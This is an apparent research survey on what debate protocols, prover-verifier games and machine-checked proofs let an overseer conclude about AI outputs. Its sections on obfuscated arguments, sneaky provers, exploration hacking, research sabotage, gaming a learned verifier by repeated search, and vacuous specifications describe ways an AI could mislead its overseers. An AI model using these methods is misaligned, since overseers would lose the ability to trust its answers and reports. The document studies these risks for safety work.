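*Challenging epistemology* (Bledin, 2008) concludes that zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs. Interactive proofs seem to challenge the traditional view that a mathematical proof is a fixed text that establishes its conclusion with certainty. Bledin rejects changing that view to allow interaction and probabilistic evidence, or even to define a proof as whatever persuades. Bledin also concludes that the supposed lessons for the philosophy of mathematics are either old or misleading, and that theoretical computer science probably doesn't need an epistemology of its own.

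Transferability is one reason to draw the line where Bledin does. Don Fallis had argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, since they accept proofs with missing steps and proofs that only a computer can check. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, a reply to Easwaran, Fallis agrees that the mathematical community's goals matter, but argues that the goals transferability serves do not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs *completely*.

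Bledin's most important conclusion for oversight is that persuasiveness is not the test of a proof. A dishonest essay can persuade a judge, and a zero-knowledge transcript can rightly persuade the verifier who tossed the coins without persuading anyone else.

An accepted run is still better evidence than a high probability alone. Easwaran compares probabilistic proofs with a ticket in a fair lottery with one winner among a million tickets. The ticket's owner can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but would have the same evidence if it were the winning ticket. By contrast, if the graphs were not isomorphic, the verifier would almost certainly have rejected within 20 rounds.

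## What a judge may infer when a debater wins

A verifier can rely on a randomised proof because a false claim would very probably have failed one of the verifier's random checks. A debate judge has a similar reason to believe the winner, since the opponent would have shown that a false claim was false. But this reason depends on the opponent, and the judge has no more reason to trust the opponent than the winner.

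### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Which questions H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make.

| Statements | The answer to question q is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
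| none | H accepts q | P |
| one | some statement x makes H accept | NP |
| two | some x makes H accept whatever the reply y | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many | the same pattern continues, alternating "some" and "whatever" | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the program needs exponential time. By a standard theorem, every such problem has the form in the last row. So for each problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

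One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she splits her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.

| Range | Alice's total | True total | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
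| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

The judge checks Alice's additions and then tests whether 15 is prime. Bob wins because 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers with n binary digits, the debate takes n rounds, although there are 2^n numbers to count.

The example also shows that Alice can win with a false total. If Bob had disputed the first-round claim about the range 0–7, which really does contain 4 primes, Alice could have told the truth from then on. The judge would have ended by confirming, say, that 7 is prime, and Alice would have won. The final check shows only that the *last* statement is true. It supports the opening claim only if Bob would have found the false half in every round. For large n, the best method of counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. If Bob can't do that many, he has to guess, and if each round has one false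 half, he guesses right every time with probability 2^(−n).

### What the second prover adds

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with a single prover can also decide everything in PSPACE, and these proofs are sound against every prover. A second prover might therefore seem to add only another party who could mislead the judge.

A second prover is useful because the computation depends on human judgement. Single-prover protocols for PSPACE need the computation as explicit code, but nobody has the code of a human judge, who is a *black box* that can only be asked questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that may consult a black box, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why. If the result depends on all of a large number of black-box answers,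 a verifier with one untrusted prover has to check every answer, whereas a verifier with a second prover can check only the answer that this prover disputes.

Debate greatly reduces how much a judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits. Suppose the computation is a circuit of s logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

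The guarantee is correspondingly weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof. The judge probably rejects a false claim whatever A does, *provided that B follows the honest strategy*. Like the operator of coalition announcement logic, this guarantee describes what B can achieve, whether or not B does so.

### Four premises behind an inference from silence

Suppose A claims φ and B produces no refutation that the judge accepts, so the judge concludes that φ is true. The formulas below are a new translation of this inference, not one from the debate literature. Ref(r) means that r refutes φ, so r is a true objection that rules φ out. Say_B(r) means that B states r, and X_J, as before, is the verdict of the judge's own algorithm.

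| Premise | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | If φ is false, it has a refutation. | ¬φ → ∃r Ref(r) |
| Discovery | If φ has a refutation, B knows one. | ∃r Ref(r) → ∃r K_B Ref(r) |
| Disclosure | If B knows a refutation, B states one. | ∃r K_B Ref(r) → ∃r (Ref(r) ∧ Say_B(r)) |
| Checking | The judge recognises any refutation that B states. | Ref(r) ∧ Say_B(r) → X_J Ref(r) |

If φ were false, the four premises would imply that the judge had accepted some refutation. It has accepted none, so φ is true. But to *know* φ, the judge has to know all four premises. An honest A also needs the condition X_J Ref(r) → Ref(r), since otherwise B could win with a bad objection.

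In the three-bit game, suppose A claims m, "most bits are 1", and B says nothing. A refutation consists of two bits that are 0. B can reveal any bits it sees, the judge can read them, and B wants to win. Existence, disclosure and checking therefore hold, and only discovery is in question.

| What B sees | Worlds in which B would be silent | m holds in |
|---|---|---|
| all three bits | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 4 of 4 |
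| the first two bits | all except 000 and 001 | 4 of 6 |
| only the first bit | all eight | 4 of 8 |

If the judge knows that B sees all the bits, B's silence is enough for the judge to know m (K_J m), although nobody has revealed any bits. If B sees only the first bit, A wins in the same way but the judge learns nothing. The judge also learns nothing if B sees every bit but has agreed to let A win, because B would then be silent in all eight worlds.

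A judge who doesn't know whether B sees all the bits or only the first can't rule out 000, because a B who sees only the first bit would be silent at 000. So K_J m is false even if B in fact sees all the bits. An outsider who knew that B sees them all could infer m from the same silence.

The judge may still be able to assign probabilities. Let π be the probability of φ before the debate, and c the probability that B would produce a refutation the judge accepts if φ were false. If B never succeeds against a true claim, the probability of φ after B's failure is

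π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

Suppose each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding when φ is false and the earlier ones hold. Then c is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and B's failure raises the probability of φ from 50% to only 74%.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

The discovery premise failed in experiments with human debaters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call the difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their recipe for such an argument is roughly this:

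1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, a winning debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. The debater may not know which assumptions are false, in which case a judge couldn't find out by questioning the debater, even if the debater answered candidly.

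Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the two statements is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one, for each X, could find the factors, which is believed to be infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than following the proof behind the test. In their experiments with physics problems, they found such arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

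Let e_i mean "step i is wrong". The opponent of an obfuscated argument with n steps is in the following position:

K_B(e_1 ∨ e_2 ∨ … ∨ e_n), but K_B e_i is false for every i.

B knows that some step is wrong, but does not know of any particular step that it is wrong. The discovery premise requires knowing a particular refutation. In the terms used for feasible knowledge, B knows a fact but not the value of a function.

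Suppose A's argument has 1,000 steps and is valid only if all of them are correct. Exactly one is wrong. B has learned in some other way that the conclusion is false, but can't work out where the error is. We can model B with 1,000 worlds, one for each possible location. Some step is wrong in all of them, but step 7 is wrong in only one. (If the argument is pure mathematics, these have to be worlds that B cannot rule out by feasible computation, because strictly B's K would include the location.)

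If B challenges a step at random, the judge finds it correct 999 times out of 1,000. The judge could also check more steps itself. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to the argument being flawless and to it having exactly one error.

| Steps checked without finding an error | Probability that the argument is flawless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9% |
| 990 | 99.0% |

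B can truthfully say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." A dishonest B would say the same about a flawless argument, and the judge would see almost the same debate in both cases. The judge will therefore accept obfuscated arguments if it accepts every long argument that survives, and reject sound ones if it rejects any long argument alleged to hide an error.

In one possible solution that Barnes and Christiano describe, the honest debater might convince the judge that the opponent would have found any error, which amounts to establishing the discovery premise. But an expert's confidence that they would have noticed an error may come from long experience, and they may have no argument for it that a layperson could check.

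Random checks work much better on robust arguments. If the conclusion fails only when at least 250 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks will expose a failed argument about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for a random search to find its flaws, and they believe that many important decisions can't be supported by such an argument.

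### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2023 paper, avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument in advance. Both the honest debater and the verifier have limited computing power. In the basic version, all parties agree on a procedure, which may include questions for human judgement, and the debate runs as follows:

1. A carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
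2. B carries it out too, and names a step that A got wrong, if there is one.
3. The verifier checks only that step, and asks a human if it depends on human judgement.

The theorem covers every procedure that takes T steps. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, while the verifier's time grows only with log T and the length of a question to the human. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the procedure is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol uses *cross-examination*, which lets the parties question separate copies of a debater, and these copies cannot communicate with each other. Without cross-examination, A and B can still repeatedly halve the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, but the verifier's time then also grows with the memory the procedure uses.

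People don't always agree, so a second version treats human answers as random. Suppose A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because it has a methodological flaw. A must state how likely a human is to agree, say 3/4. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters, and A wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to 3/4. For this version to work, the result must not be too sensitive to the probabilities of human answers. If changing each probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of human judgements grows with K². The constants are large, so even for K = 1 the protocol as written draws about 20 million samples.

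The protocol secures three of the four premises, under its assumptions:

- Existence: if A's result is wrong, at least one recorded step is wrong.
- Discovery: B can find a wrong step by repeating the procedure, provided B can accurately predict what a human would answer at each step.
- Checking: the judge has to assess only one step.

Disclosure is different because the theorem assumes that B follows the honest strategy, and zero-sum training is supposed to make it do so. After training, the developers would run the debates without human feedback and trust A's output as long as B raised no flaw. Users would then be relying on B's silence, so all four premises would have to hold in their case too.

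The drawback is that A must write out a complete argument that a human could in principle check from beginning to end. A can do this for the thousand-step argument, and B can go through the steps. The false claim about RSA-2048 fails because A can't write down a check of every possible factor. But A also can't use the protocol for a true conclusion that it reached by intuition, or by a calculation with no readable record of manageable length.

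### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the error. Debater A, the prover, breaks claims down, and debater B, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. A answers the question, and B states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A bets on whether B's estimate for the current claim is too high or too low, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
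3. B gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to these subclaims.
4. A wins or loses the bet depending on how B's earlier estimate compares with what the new estimates imply.
5. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of B's new estimates.

A's reward in each round is proportional to B's error and is positive only if A bet in the right direction. The stakes grow each round, so an honest A who catches B only in a late round still has a net gain.

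Suppose A presents the flawed thousand-step argument in three rounds, with ten subclaims in each. B doesn't know where the error is, so it gives each of the first ten subclaims a 1/10 chance of being wrong. A doesn't know either, and will probably pick a correct subclaim, so B's estimate for it is off by only 1/10. If A continues in this way, B's estimates are off by only 1/100 in the second round and 1/1,000 in the third. A gets almost no reward because it cannot show where B's estimates are wrong. An error that nobody can locate therefore helps B, whereas in ordinary recursive debate it helps A.

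An honest A with a flawless thousand-step argument has the same problem, since B can again give every subclaim a small chance of being wrong. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the majority requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If the claim instead requires all of q steps to be correct, ρ is q.

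The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with d rounds:

- Completeness: suppose that, on nearly all questions, A can answer every subclaim that may come up and its arguments are ρ-stable. Then an honest A can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on those questions, whatever B does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of A, there is a strategy for B that holds A's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the proportion of questions that A answers correctly and η is a small error term. B needs more computation than A, but only by a limited factor.

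An A that answers 60% of the questions correctly can therefore earn only about 60% of what honesty guarantees. The first preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three people who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest A. But an honest A can lose with an unstable argument, so the judge can't infer from A's defeat that the claim is false.

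The theorem is also a limited basis for trust. It concerns averages over many questions, so A's payoff in one debate is only weak evidence about that question. B's strategy depends on A's, and the proof constructs it using correct answers that nobody has during training. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The bound on B's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is over a billion for ten subclaims, so A has to divide its claims into very few parts.

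### Choosing steps at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes several of these limits. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round. A human judges the last subclaim.

Bob gives each subclaim a weight, then picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The weights depend on the structure of the argument, because any set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which is equivalent to the stability parameter above.

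This works even in the three-bit game. Suppose Alice claims m and states all three bits, and Bob sees none of them.

| Bits Alice states | Smallest changes that would make m false | Weights | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false bit if m is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | the first bit, or the second | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | any two bits | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | at least 2/3 |

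The general proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Correcting all her false answers would then change the conclusion.
2. So her false answers have a total weight of at least 1.
3. The total weight of all the answers is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. Alice now has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

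With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. If Alice wins one debate, a judge who was 50% confident in her claim can be only 50.4% confident based on that guarantee. If she wins about 300 in a row, the judge can be 99% confident. With 99 subclaims per round, checking everything would take 99³, or almost a million, human judgements.

Unlike the earlier theorem, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. Bob doesn't have to know whether any subclaim is true, so a simple program that the judge trusts could do his part. The judge would then no longer have to assume anything about the abilities and motives of a second AI system. The judge would still need reliable human answers and a correct rule for combining them, which all parties have to accept at the outset.

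The protocol doesn't help with the thousand-step argument, where ρ is 1,000 if all the steps are subclaims of a single round. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol in this framework would do much better. For a checker to be right 95% of the time, whether or not the argument contains an error, the judge and the honest opponent together must consult human judgement at least 900 times. A better protocol would need more than answers from a black box. The prover-estimator paper suggests using machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be sensitive, and debate for the rest.

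Chen and colleagues use only one prover because they think debate's assumption of two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. If the result of a computation stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, a verifier can check a single prover with a number of human judgements that grows roughly with 1/ε. They suggest making tasks this robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing doesn't help if people make the same mistake each time.

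### What a safety case would still have to show

These theorems describe how ideal players behave. A developer who wants to rely on debate has to show that the trained system plays in this way, and that its remaining errors are tolerable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how that might go. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

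1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers to only a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because debate training continues.
4. Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim covers discovery and disclosure. The main threat is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it, and its training results could still level off as if it had learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. One idea is to keep A fixed and train B further against it. If A's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that A was not holding back.

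The second claim covers existence and checking. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run, in which a human judges the end of every line of argument and counterargument. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must arrive at the truth. It could fail if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, so that every final statement was true but the argument as a whole was invalid. A human who saw only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Some well-founded beliefs may also have no step-by-step argument, such as a researcher's sense that a project will fail. Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but systematic ones won't.

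For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, which is 10 on average. Since nobody knows which errors escape detection, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses them as harmfully as it can. The developer must then show that effective sabotage would take considerably more than 10 bad actions. It must also prevent errors from accumulating across runs, and Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the isolated data centre after each run to do this. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

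*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for mostly trying to justify a system that already exists, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the problem that a debate transcript can disclose information it shouldn't, even if every debater is honest.

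Readers of the forum version published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) objected to the premises themselves. One argued that solving exploration hacking in general may be nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem, because it would mean being able to make an AI system reveal anything it knows that we could verify. Another expected two superhuman debaters to compete to manipulate the judge. One of the sketch's authors replied that this was uncertain, but that recursive debate at least lets a single inconsistency decide the game, so a debater can't bury it among many other claims.

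A third objection was that debates may reach questions that people have never considered, where their judgement is unreliable or easy to exploit. The checking premise could then fail during training, and the debaters would learn from the judge's mistaken verdicts. An author replied by comparing human judgement to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but works well within limits that physicists could recognise before they had a better theory. Similarly, a debater might be able to show that a question is outside the range where human judgement has proved reliable, and the protocol could then decline to answer it.

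## Trained verifiers and machine-checked proofs

The debate protocols end with a judge, usually a person, checking one small claim, and nobody can prove that people do this reliably. Researchers have tried replacing the person with a neural network that learns to check claims by playing against a prover, and with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal proofs step by step.

### Learning what to check

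The prover in a prover-verifier game always argues for "yes", so it and the verifier want the same thing when "yes" is right and are opponents when it is wrong. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues look for games whose equilibria are perfectly complete and sound. This depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the problem, and most of the eight arrangements fail. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that problem, and it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both commit at once, before seeing the problem, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores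 every message, because neither player can improve on it alone.

If the verifier is able to carry out a complete and sound protocol, every equilibrium gives one only when the verifier commits first, without having seen the problem. Training for that version takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained for the simultaneous version and then tested the result.

In one experiment, each picture was a grid of 10 × 10 squares containing a plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the picture, and the prover's message could tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch that looked most convincing.

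The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training by learning to recognise some habit of this particular prover, without checking anything. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further and by using an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept.

| The verifier trained with | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, against the improved prover | False claims rejected, against optimised messages |
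|---|---|---|---|
| a prover that always argues for "yes" | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| a cooperative prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The original table labels the last two columns "precision", while its caption refers to specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity fits, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero.)

A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted everything. The other verifier did very well, but Anil and colleagues concede that it might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

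### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models at the AI company OpenAI. A single model acted as the prover and solved grade-school maths problems in either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

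Training went in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers. Then the prover learned to convince this verifier. Both models restarted from their original weights for the next round, with the new solutions added to the verifier's training data.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. They were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth, and when the two had equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these cases, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier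 that resembles it.

To test the verifiers, they trained new sneaky provers under three reward schemes. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of these provers to break a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Until round 4, two of the three could still break a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Under two of the schemes, an attack counted as "breaking" a verifier only if 95% of the sneaky solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly, on average, as correct solutions from the helpful prover. An attack could fail by this standard and still produce some wrong solutions that the verifier would have accepted.

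Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became largely unintelligible and the contractors judged them less accurately. In the game, by contrast, the contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss known as the *legibility tax*.

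In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as their errors grew subtler. The game therefore also trains a better deceiver, and a person checking a solution can't see which role the prover was in. Developers would deploy only the helpful role, but this protects the overseer only if the model really follows its instruction to be helpful.

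The method also needs problems whose answers the developers already know, because both players' rewards depend on those answers. An overseer most needs a verifier for questions whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legible reasoning will carry over to such questions, but they trained on a single set of maths problems and did not test this.

### What a learned verifier's acceptance supports

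Zhang and colleagues ask of each guarantee in this field whether it limits false acceptance for every strategy of the prover, or only limits an average error over some distribution of tasks. For a learned verifier, tests can give only the second kind. Let Π be the set of provers in the tests and X_V φ the verifier's verdict that φ is true. Then the tests support this statement:

Pr(X_V φ | φ is false) ≤ β, for provers in Π and problems like those in the tests.

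The soundness of an interactive proof is a similar bound without the restriction to Π, and the restriction matters a great deal. Suppose a verifier accepts only one in 10,000 of the wrong solutions that the test provers write. A dishonest prover with a copy of this verifier writes 50,000 wrong solutions to a problem, tests them on the copy, and submits one that passes. If each wrong solution has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the prover has a 99.3% chance of finding one that does. The verifier's error rate on ordinary wrong solutions hasn't changed, but its acceptance of this prover's solution is almost no evidence that the solution is correct.

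The same search would not help a cheating prover in the square-root protocol, because the verifier there tosses a new coin after the prover has committed. A learned verifier that always gives the same score to the same text lacks this protection. In Fischer and Zuck's terms, it has a belief rather than knowledge, and the belief's error rate holds for a certain population of provers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game so that the verifier can question one or more provers. It places earlier protocols in a common framework, adds several new ones and tests them on two tasks, graph isomorphism and checking code with language models. Graph isomorphism is a useful test case because researchers can compare what the networks learn with the known sound protocol. The theory can show that a game's equilibria correspond to valid proof systems. But relying on a particular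 trained verifier also requires evidence that training reached an equilibrium, which tests against further provers can support but not prove.

One follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the prover's work between two models. A fixed *solver* finds the answer, and a *translator* turns the solver's convoluted solution into a proof that the verifier can check. The solver can therefore reason in whatever way works best, legible or not. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division.

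The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. If it is wrong, a sound verifier would reject every proof the translator could write, so acceptance would still be good evidence for the answer. It would be much weaker evidence about how the solver reached the answer, because the translator could find a different argument for it. An overseer who wants to know whether the solver reasoned honestly would need other evidence.

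### Training only the prover

*Self-proving models*, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the problem of the learned verifier. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, a person specifies the verifier by hand instead of training it, and the verifier interactively checks each answer the trained model gives.

The greatest common divisor illustrates why this helps. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. It adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks two things:

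1. 18 divides both numbers (252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18).
2. The equation is correct (1,008 − 990 = 18).

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore divides 18. So no common divisor can be larger than 18. This argument doesn't depend on which model produced the answer or how many attempts it made, so anyone who understands it can rely on the check. Training affects only completeness, which is how often the model produces an answer and a proof that pass.

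This approach works only for tasks that already have a sound verifier. A verifier for greatest common divisors takes two lines, but nobody has one for a policy recommendation or a research plan.

### A small program that checks every step

A proof assistant is a fixed verifier for anything a prover can state and prove in the assistant's formal language. Lean and Rocq are widely used examples. The prover supplies a statement and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules.

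Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing machine-checked proofs suits language models well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Even if a prover makes 50,000 attempts, any proof the checker accepts is valid.

The reflection axiom of the Logic of Proofs, t:φ → φ, therefore fairly describes an accepted proof t, provided the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are true. The overseer must also check that the prover has added no axioms of its own and has not used Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author leave out part of a proof. A program can list the axioms and search for the keyword, and none of these conditions requires the prover to be honest.

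Machine-checked proofs can now be far longer than a person could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

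Someone can rely on the new proof without reading it if they check that the Lean statement means that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. That is easy here because the statement involves only addition and powers of whole numbers.

### What the statement leaves out

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

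Nobody will read these proofs either, because they are too long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length in its title, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines of Rocq.

The libraries come from a Google project that tests them by *fuzzing*, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. Fuzzing can cover only the inputs somebody tries. The proofs cover every input up to a certain size, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists what the statement is limited to:

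- The proofs apply to 239 entry points, which are the places where the test programs call the libraries.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- The conclusion is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A program that calls one of the libraries in some other way could still crash it. The statement also doesn't require the output to be right. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy it, as long as it always exited normally. Ruling out memory errors is still very useful, because many serious attacks exploit them. But a manager who hears that the library is "verified" may believe that much more has been proved.

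Let φ be the formal statement and χ what the overseer wanted to know. An accepted proof gives the overseer φ. To conclude χ, they also need φ → χ, which the kernel can't check because χ exists only in the overseer's head or in an ordinary sentence. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about a case where an engineer had a model formalise some code, which led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. They agree that the bugs were real and that the method is excellent for finding them. But it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, and as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system.

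The specification can be too weak without looking weak. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a common compression library. An obvious requirement of a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement, so somebody has to think of adding that the compressed file should usually be smaller.

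A specification can also be empty. Every program satisfies "if the input is shorter than 10 bytes and longer than 20 bytes, the program is safe", because no such input exists. The contradiction is obvious here, but it would be harder to notice if it followed from forty definitions. An author might write such a specification by accident, and a dishonest prover could do so deliberately if it is allowed to choose the specification as well as the proof. The safest arrangement is for the overseer to write the specification before the prover starts, though the overseer may then need help writing it.

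### A valid proof of a different argument

An overseer may also want to check an argument that already exists in ordinary language, such as a debater's case. One way is to have a model translate the argument into Lean and see whether the kernel accepts the result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this can go wrong even if the statement is translated perfectly.

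The theorem in their simplest example is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot the theorem with a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

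In symbols, the overseer submitted an argument s and received a term t with t:φ. The overseer may conclude φ, but has learned nothing about whether s is evidence for φ. Lean's acceptance of t would mislead an overseer who wanted to know whether a debater reasons well.

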